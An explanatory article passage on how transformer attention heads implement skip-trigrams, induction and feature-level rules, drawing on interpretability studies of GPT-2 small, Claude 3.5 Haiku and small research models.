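Neel Nanda also thinks one-layer models clearly do more than apply skip-trigrams. In what he called a quick brainstorm, he suggested several things they may do besides letting scores fall with distance.

An attention head's scores give some skip-trigrams priority over others, so one can prevent another from applying even when each would have an effect on its own. Suppose "believe" scores 6 from "in" and raises the logit of "God", and it replaces one of the six other tokens in the "keep" example. The weight on "keep" then falls to about 0.06, and the logit of "mind" rises by 0.3 instead of 4.

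The scores also determine how much repeating a source token matters. In Nanda's example, only the start marker and a source token A get noticeable attention. If the marker scores 0 and A scores 10, a single A gets over 99.99% of the weight, and further copies change almost nothing. If the marker scores 5 and A scores 0, one copy gets 0.7% of the weight, two together get 1.3% and ten together get 6.3%, so the effect grows almost in proportion to the count.

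A head could use this to detect what kind of text it is in. Words such as "return" and "yield", and tokens for indented lines, are much more common in Python than elsewhere. A head that attends to them from any current token could raise the logits of all words that are common in Python. Suppose each of these Python tokens and the start marker score 5, all other tokens get negligible weight, and a total weight of 1 on the Python tokens raises the logit of "self", a common word in Python, by 3.

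| Python tokens in the text | Their combined weight | Rise in the logit of "self" | Rise if each token added 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 2.7 | 15 |

A rise of 15 would multiply the odds of "self" by more than 3 million. Ten Python keywords are only slightly better evidence than three that a text is a program, so simply adding their effects would count nearly the same evidence repeatedly. The limit on total attention therefore improves the predictions in this case.

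Nanda's other suggestion is closer to a list of skip-trigrams. A tokenizer may split "can't" and "don't" so that both end in the token "'t", and only the token before it shows which word the text contains. A head that attends mainly to the previous token can supply this information. Nanda calls the pattern a skip bigram, because the token in between, "'t", has little influence on it.

### How well a list describes a language model

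None of this shows how much competition matters in ordinary text. The most direct test came from REMIX, a month-long programme on how transformers work internally, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research first ran in the winter of 2022–23. Some participants investigated how closely a trained one-layer language model resembles a collection of bigrams and skip-trigrams. Shlegeris summed up their findings by saying that such a collection describes the model "somewhat but not excellently".

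Shlegeris gave no figures and called it the best summary he had at the time, so it is weak evidence. A better test would measure how much of attention's improvement over a bigram model the best possible list could reproduce. A list that reproduced 95% of it would be a good working description despite the counterexample, while one that reproduced half would miss much of what the layer does. Shlegeris also said he had seen no persuasive evidence either way on whether the approximation helps people understand models in practice. Competition also occurs outside invented tasks. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) found many cases in the first layer of GPT-2 small where one word suppresses the effect of another.

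## Skip-trigrams in deeper models, where features take the place of words

In a one-layer model, the attention score from "in" to "keep" depends on those two tokens and perhaps on their positions. A head in a second layer works with vectors that already contain information the first layer moved from other words, so its scores can depend on those words too. A table of word pairs can't represent such patterns, which is one reason researchers describe deeper models in terms of features instead of words.

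### What a second layer adds

Without feed-forward layers, the vector at position j after the first layer is

x′_j = W_E t_j + Σ_h Σ_{m≤j} a^h(j,m) W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_m

A second-layer head computes its queries, keys and values from x′_j instead of the plain token embedding. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three kinds, depending on whether the moved information enters the queries, the keys or the values.

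Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the previous token. In "keep the files up to", it adds information about "up" to the vector at "to". The query at "to" then depends on both words, so a second-layer head can give "keep" a high score when "to" follows "up" and a low score when it follows any other word. This produces the pattern keep … up to → date, in which the destination is the phrase "up to". In a one-layer model, s(to, keep) is the same at every "to".

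A later head can use information that an earlier head has moved between tokens. If the information is in the keys, the later head can select a source token by its neighbours, such as a "Sally" that came right after "Aunt". If it is in the values, a word can affect the prediction in two steps. Suppose a first-layer head moves information from "keep" to "deadline" with a weight of 0.5, and a second-layer head attends from "in" to "deadline" with a weight of 0.8. Then "keep" affects the prediction with a combined weight of 0.4, even if the second-layer head doesn't attend to "keep" at all.

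### An induction head, step by step

An induction head uses information moved into its keys to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose the tokenizer splits the invented name "Gigamuru" into "Gig", "am" and "uru". After the text "Gigamuru laughed because Gig", the next token should be "am".

At each position, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and adds information about it. A second-layer head then gives a high score to any position where this information matches the current token. In this invented example, a matching position scores 8 and every other position scores 0.

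| Token | Trace from the first-layer head | Score from the last "Gig" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gig | None | 0 | 0.0003 |
| am | Gig | 8 | 0.998 |
| uru | am | 0 | 0.0003 |
| laughed | uru | 0 | 0.0003 |
| because | laughed | 0 | 0.0003 |
| Gig (current) | because | 0 | 0.0003 |

The second-layer head copies what it attends to. If a weight of 1 on "am" raises its logit by 5, the odds of "am" grow by a factor of about 147. Once "am" is the current token, it matches the trace at "uru", and the head completes the name.

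A one-layer copying head could also raise "am" after "Gig", but only if training had given s(Gig, am) a high value. That score would be the same in "I am late for the Gig", where "am" never followed "Gig". A skip-trigram depends on links between particular tokens learned in training, while an induction head checks whether the trace equals the current token, whatever that token is. Elhage and colleagues found that the induction heads in their two-layer models continued repeated sequences even when the tokens were random.

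### Why one layer is not enough

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer needs to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve this task for texts of any given length. They show this by counting how much information a single layer can carry to the last position.

An example text consists of n pairs of tokens followed by a final token X. The first token is X in one pair and a filler in all the others. The second token of each pair can be any ordinary word. The correct prediction after the final X is the word that follows the earlier X.

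At the last position, each head multiplies every value by the exponential of its attention score, adds up the results, and divides the total by the sum of the exponentials. In a single layer, what a word adds to these two sums depends only on the word, its position and the final X. Where the earlier X is makes no difference, because no earlier layer has added information about what came before the word. The n words therefore add the same amounts wherever the earlier X is. The model must be able to recover any one of the n words from these amounts, so they must contain enough information for the whole list.

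With H heads of dimension d_h and p bits per number, the sums hold H(d_h + 1)p bits, so the task is impossible unless

H(d_h + 1)p ≥ n log₂ M

where M is the number of possible words. For 12 heads of dimension 64 and numbers of 16 bits, the left side is 12,480. With 50,000 possible words, each word takes about 15.6 bits, so such a layer cannot handle more than about 800 pairs, or a text of 1,600 tokens. A feed-forward layer after the heads would not help, since it can only use what the heads deliver.

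The bound applies to perfect performance on every possible text of this form. A one-layer model can still predict many repetitions in ordinary writing, because most repeated words are plausible after the current word anyway.

### From words to features

In deeper layers, the vector at "Vancouver" encodes more than the token itself. It may also encode that the word names a city, that the city is in Canada, and that the sentence is about languages. Researchers call such properties features, and usually assume that each one corresponds to a direction in activation space.

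A sparse autoencoder finds candidates for these directions. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x_i ≈ Σ_m f_m(x_i) d_m

Here d_m is the direction of feature m, and f_m(x_i) is its activation at position i, which is zero for most features and never negative. Training penalises both the error of the sum and the total activation, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time.

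Substituting this sum into the formulas for a head gives the same two kinds of terms as before. The attention score becomes

Σ_m Σ_n f_m(x_i) f_n(x_j) S(m,n), with S(m,n) = (W_Q d_m) · (W_K d_n) / 8

and the effect of position j on an output u, at an attention weight of 1, becomes

Σ_n f_n(x_j) V(n,u)

S(m,n) replaces s(B,A), and V(n,u) replaces o(A,C). If every token had exactly one feature of its own, S and V would be the QK and OV tables.

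Friedman and colleagues illustrate the result with "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". One pair of entries can cover Vancouver, Toronto, Calgary and every other city that activates the feature. If the destination is also a feature, covering five verbs such as "speaks" and "talks", then with 20 cities one feature-level pattern replaces 100 token-level patterns. The pattern also applies to a city that never occurred with "speaks" in training, provided the model has learned from other texts that the city is Canadian.

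Montreal is an exception, because most people there speak French. A second feature, specific to Montreal, can correct the prediction. Suppose "speaks" gives the Canadian-city feature a score of 3, and this feature raises "English" by 3. The Montreal feature adds 2 to the score and subtracts 4 from the effect, so the word "Montreal", which has both features, scores 5 and lowers "English" by 1. Six other tokens score 0 and have no effect.

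| Cities in the text | Weight on "Vancouver" | Weight on "Montreal" | Change in the logit of "English" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.77 | – | +2.3 |
| Montreal | – | 0.96 | −1.0 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.85 | −0.5 |

Friedman and colleagues call the second pattern an absence rule, because the output depends on Montreal being absent. They write it "[Montreal] … speaks ↛ English".

Real feature tables contain similar but noisier generalisations. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams* describes a head in which a feature for scientific contexts promotes a feature for completed actions in the past tense, the usual tense for reporting experiments. But many of the features had poor automatic labels. For example, one labelled "product descriptions" kept appearing in unrelated text.

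### Rules for the heads of GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues ran the most direct test of how well such patterns describe a real model. They studied all the heads of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. For the vectors that enter each attention layer, they used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features. For the outputs, they trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features for each head, using 2 billion tokens of web text in sequences of 64 tokens. They adapted this method from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), who had trained one autoencoder on the combined output of all heads in a layer and found features for long-range context, short-range context and induction.

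The output of each of their rules is therefore a feature of the head's output, not a next token. A rule states that this feature becomes active when the current position has feature q and some earlier position has feature k. The study leaves open how the feature later changes the model's predictions.

With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of k and q. To narrow them down, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 source features that most strongly promote the output feature and, for each, the 100 destination features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways. The first was to multiply the attention score by the effect on the output, which requires only the model's weights. The second was to estimate, from a small set of texts, how much the output feature would change if the pair's score changed slightly.

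To test the rules, they drew 100 random output features from each head. For each feature, they collected the 100 prefixes (text beginnings) on which it was most active and 100 random ones on which it was inactive, then set aside half for evaluation. The appendix gives 150 of each, split into three parts, but either way the final test has 50 active and 50 inactive prefixes per feature. The rules predict that a feature is active if the prefix contains at least one of their pairs for which both the attention score and the effect on the output are above zero.

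Friedman and colleagues measured precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall, the share of real activations that the rules predicted, allowing 10 to 1,000 rules per feature. The approximation improved with more rules. The ranking based on texts reached a higher recall with fewer rules, but its precision was lower. They conclude that about 100 rules describe a majority of features well. They plot precision and recall as curves without giving the values, so it is hard to tell how high a standard they mean by "well".

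Features in later layers needed more rules and still had lower scores. One likely reason is composition, since a rule in a later layer may depend on patterns from earlier layers and take a longer form, such as [a] … [b] … [c] → d. Friedman and colleagues also suspect that the input features are partly responsible, because the autoencoder learned them for a different purpose and they may not be the best units for describing attention. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

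### "If … then" and a feature for vehicles

In the first layer, each input vector corresponds to one token and its position, so one can read the rules as ordinary words. For example, one output feature is active at "then" in sentences like "If that's his attitude, then", and the pair "If" and "then" accounts for most of the feature's behaviour. Its strongest source is "If", with an effect of 0.139 on the output feature. The strongest destination for "If" is "then", with an attention score of 0.132, followed by "Then" (0.089) and "you" (0.088).

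Another feature in the same layer is active in many texts about cars. Its sources include "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck", and the destinations for "vehicle" include "sober", "cruise" and "accelerate". Any one of these pairs is enough to activate the feature, so explaining it takes a list of pairs. Even a list of a hundred such rules can still be easy to understand, because the rules do not affect one another.

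### The word "twitter" and other absence rules

A third first-layer feature is active at "com" near the end of web addresses. The source is the colon and two slashes that follow "http". The feature is active in an address at cnbc.com but not in one at twitter.com. At "com", the slashes have an attention score of 0.079 and an effect on the output feature of 0.119, while "twitter" has a score of 0.097 and an effect of −0.007. Because its own effect is close to zero, "twitter" suppresses the feature almost only by taking attention away from the slashes, much as "def" did to "keep".

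To find out how common this is, Friedman and colleagues took the strongest pair for each output feature and searched for a distractor, a third feature that gets a higher attention score from the same destination and has a negative effect on the output. In the abstract, they report absence rules in over a fourth of features in the first layer, but in the introduction they report a distractor for over a third. The appendix plots the share for every layer but gives no numbers, so it doesn't resolve the difference. "Over a fourth" is the safer figure because it is true in either case. The plot does show that distractors become more common in higher layers, which is consistent with the paper's statement that a majority of features have one.

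These figures are counts of distractors in the weights. In actual texts that contained a rule's source and destination, the distractor was also present in 5% to 25% of cases, depending on the layer. The output feature tended to be less active when the distractor was present.

That comparison could reflect some other difference between the texts, so Friedman and colleagues also changed the texts directly. For features in the first layer, they found the token that most strongly activates the distractor and inserted copies of it at the beginning of texts that contained the source and destination. The output feature became less active on average, and more copies reduced its activity further. This is good evidence that the distractors have a causal effect, but the size of the effect is less certain because any inserted token takes some attention and shifts the positions of the others. Inserting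 neutral words in the same way would show how much of the drop is due to the distractor itself.

People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or by having a language model read them. Absence rules are easy to miss this way, because someone who reads a hundred web addresses without "twitter" has little reason to notice that the word is missing.

### Features that count

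Some output features depend on how often a word occurs. One feature of a first-layer head is more active when "games" appears several times. In four of its most active examples, its activation peaks at 0.79 in a text with four occurrences of the word, 0.63 in one with three, and 0.58 and 0.51 in two with two each. As in Nanda's example of repeated source tokens, this works if another token, such as the start marker, receives part of the attention.

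A head can also compare two counts. If opening brackets raise an output and closing brackets lower it by the same amount, a head that attends evenly to both computes whether there have been more opening brackets than closing ones. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work on this construction. They isolate only a few counting features in GPT-2 small and do not estimate how many there are.

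### What the test leaves unknown

The feature is active in half of the test examples, but a typical sparse feature is inactive almost everywhere. Suppose a feature is active at 1% of positions, and its rules detect 90% of these but also wrongly predict activity at 10% of the others. In a balanced test, precision is 90%. In 1,000 positions of ordinary text, the rules would detect 9 of the 10 active positions and wrongly predict activity at 99 others, so precision would be about 8%. Even a rule that always predicts activity gets 100% recall and 50% precision in the balanced test.

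The choice of examples also makes the test easier. The active examples are the strongest ones, where the source and destination are probably clearest, and random inactive examples seldom resemble them. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this choice favours recall over precision. A harder test would include weak activations and texts that contain "If … then" but do not activate the feature.

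With sequences of 64 tokens, the source can be at most 63 tokens back. The study therefore cannot show whether "If" still has an effect from 500 tokens away, or how much the tokens in between would dilute it. Longer texts would also produce more accidental matches, since a rule applies if its source occurs anywhere earlier. If each earlier token has a 0.2% chance of matching one of a feature's sources, the chance of at least one match is about 12% over 63 tokens and about 86% over 999.

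The rules also leave out some of what a head computes. In each rule, the same feature attracts attention and determines the effect. But a head might attend to the previous token because of its position, while the effect depends on whether that token is an adjective. A single pair also cannot represent a case in which "If" gets a high score because it matches "then" but loses most of that score because it is far away.

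### Features that several heads share

Friedman and colleagues analyse one head at a time, which works only if each feature belongs to a single head. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested that assumption in 2025 on an 18-layer transformer. *Progress on Attention* describes their results as preliminary.

Their main tool is the multitoken transcoder, a replacement for an attention layer in which each feature has its own way of moving information. The output at position i is

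Σ_f d_f Σ_j A_f(i,j) e_f(x_j), with A_f(i,j) = Σ_h ℓ_f(h) a^h(i,j)

Here e_f(x_j) is the activation of feature f at the source position, and d_f is the direction that the feature adds at the destination. The transcoder learns the numbers ℓ_f(h), which determine how much the feature uses the attention of each head in the original layer. A feature for keep … in → mind would be active at "keep", use heads that attend from "in" to "keep", and add a direction that makes "mind" more likely.

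Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features and compared them with versions that limited each feature to one head. At the same reconstruction error, the single-head versions usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features. Their features were also harder to interpret and more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues regard this as moderate evidence that attention features are spread over several heads, as in the toy models of attention superposition.

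They also asked whether skip-trigrams are a separate class of operation. A skip-trigram needs to move only one fact, such as that "keep" occurred, so one dimension is enough. An induction head has to move the identity of any token, which takes many dimensions. Each transcoder feature has only one dimension, so an operation that needs many should appear as a large group of features that use the same heads in the same proportions. If there were two kinds of operation, there should be many small groups and a few large ones.

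When they grouped the features by the heads they used, they instead found a smooth range of group sizes, which followed a power law regardless of the number of groups. They found the same with an autoencoder trained on two layers together, so the restriction to one layer probably did not hide a division. Induction may have wide and narrow forms, and some versions of skip-trigrams may move several facts at once. However, because the method groups features by their heads, it would put two unrelated skip-trigrams in the same group if they used the same heads.

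Larger models may still have skip-trigrams despite this result. When Jermyn and colleagues earlier tried to replace an attention layer with a wider one, they found individual heads that implemented specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction. They used a penalty meant to give each independent skip-trigram its own head, with rank-one QK and OV matrices. The results were messy, which they attribute mostly to difficulty training the wide layer.

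Other transcoder features fit the A … B → C pattern poorly. One attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. No word or fixed category identifies the source, because a 2 would not be surprising in a list of 2s.

Information also seems to be spread across layers. An autoencoder trained jointly on the values of layers 4 and 10 needed roughly half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. Describing one layer at a time, let alone one head, may therefore split a single pattern.

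### Tracing why a head attends where it does

A multitoken transcoder takes its attention weights from the original model, so it cannot explain them. Kamath and colleagues address this with QK attributions. For a particular text, this method lists the largest of the terms f_m(x_i) f_n(x_j) S(m,n) that make up an attention score, along with terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

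In the "Aunt Sally" text, the method shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" after the second "Aunt". First, some heads attend from "Sally" to the first "Aunt", mainly because a first-name feature at "Sally" matches a title feature that is also active on "Mr.". These heads add the information that Sally is the name of an aunt. This step is close to a feature-level skip-trigram: [title] … [first name] → "name of an aunt or uncle".

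Other heads then attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". Names in general raise their attention score, and names of aunts and uncles raise it further. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys at "Sally", in 3–10% of the model's heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and instead predicted other common names for aunts. Kamath and colleagues think they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to "Sally". When they froze the attention of all other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

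The simple induction head matches only the identity of the previous token, while Haiku combines several kinds of match. After "Aunt Mary Sue" and a later "Aunt Mary", it predicts "Sue". A feature for "Mary" at the current position matches a feature for "the token after Mary" at "Sue", as in the Gigamuru example. Features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions also match each other, and both kinds of match contribute to the same score.

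In another of their examples, the attention score has a larger role than in a skip-trigram. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads gives "banana" a higher score when the current colour is yellow and a lower one when it is red, and another set does the reverse. The first set then promotes features for plausible statements, and the second promotes features for contradictory ones. When Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The heads compare the two words through their attention scores, and the answer depends on which set attends to "banana".

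QK attributions explain attention scores, but attention weights also depend on the scores of all other positions. The method lists negative terms and terms for competing positions, but a researcher has to find the important ones by hand. An absence rule such as the one for "twitter" would be easy to overlook here too. Each analysis also covers a single text, so it can identify a skip-trigram in that text but can't show how generally it applies.

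### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and produces one direction in its output. Training favours decompositions in which only a few subcomponents matter for any given text, and requires that the model still work when an adversarial search removes the others in the most damaging combination it can find.

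They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Queries and keys come from separate matrices, so the attention score splits into a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, much like the sum over features. A pair can span several heads.

One pair in the second layer closely resembles the attention half of a skip-trigram. The query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems", and the key subcomponent responds to "it". Together they make these verbs attend to an earlier "it", mostly in one head and less in a second. The pair does not respond to "he is" or "they are". A second pair acts similarly for "there" and "here", as in "there is". This helps prediction because "it is" and "there is" are followed by different kinds of text.

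In the first pair, a verb late in a text also often attends to an "it" from an earlier, unrelated sentence, which is the mistake one would expect of a skip-trigram. Bushnaq and colleagues call the detector overzealous and suspect that a better model would have a better one. They did not trace how later layers use the information, so the output of the pattern remains unknown.

Such pairs may account for only a small part of attention. In the same layer, one query subcomponent matters on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Together they direct attention to recent tokens across several heads, and removing the query subcomponent sharply reduces that attention. The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Bushnaq and colleagues report that most of the attention scores in this layer involve at least one subcomponent that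 is almost always active. Those scores depend mainly on position or on the source token, and hardly at all on the destination word.

A pattern in the model's predictions can therefore look like a skip-trigram even if the model doesn't compute it as one. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, which suggests the skip-trigram princess … lost → her. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the prediction to two main routes. In the first, attention in the last layer copies the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". When they removed the subcomponent that writes this information, the top prediction became "his". In the second, a feed-forward layer detects that "lost" is a verb and makes pronouns more likely. The query and key subcomponents on the first route are active on almost every token, so the head attends to "princess" because it is the previous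 token, not because of a specific match between "princess" and "lost".

Even this account is incomplete. It shows one way to produce the prediction, but the full model also depends on many other parts that limit one another's effects. Six subcomponents on the two routes give "her" a probability of 0.895 when they run alone, and they also work for "The lady lost". But when the other subcomponents are partly restored, in a combination chosen to do the most harm to the prediction, the probability falls below 0.0005. A larger set of 150 subcomponents kept it at 0.443 in the same kind of test.
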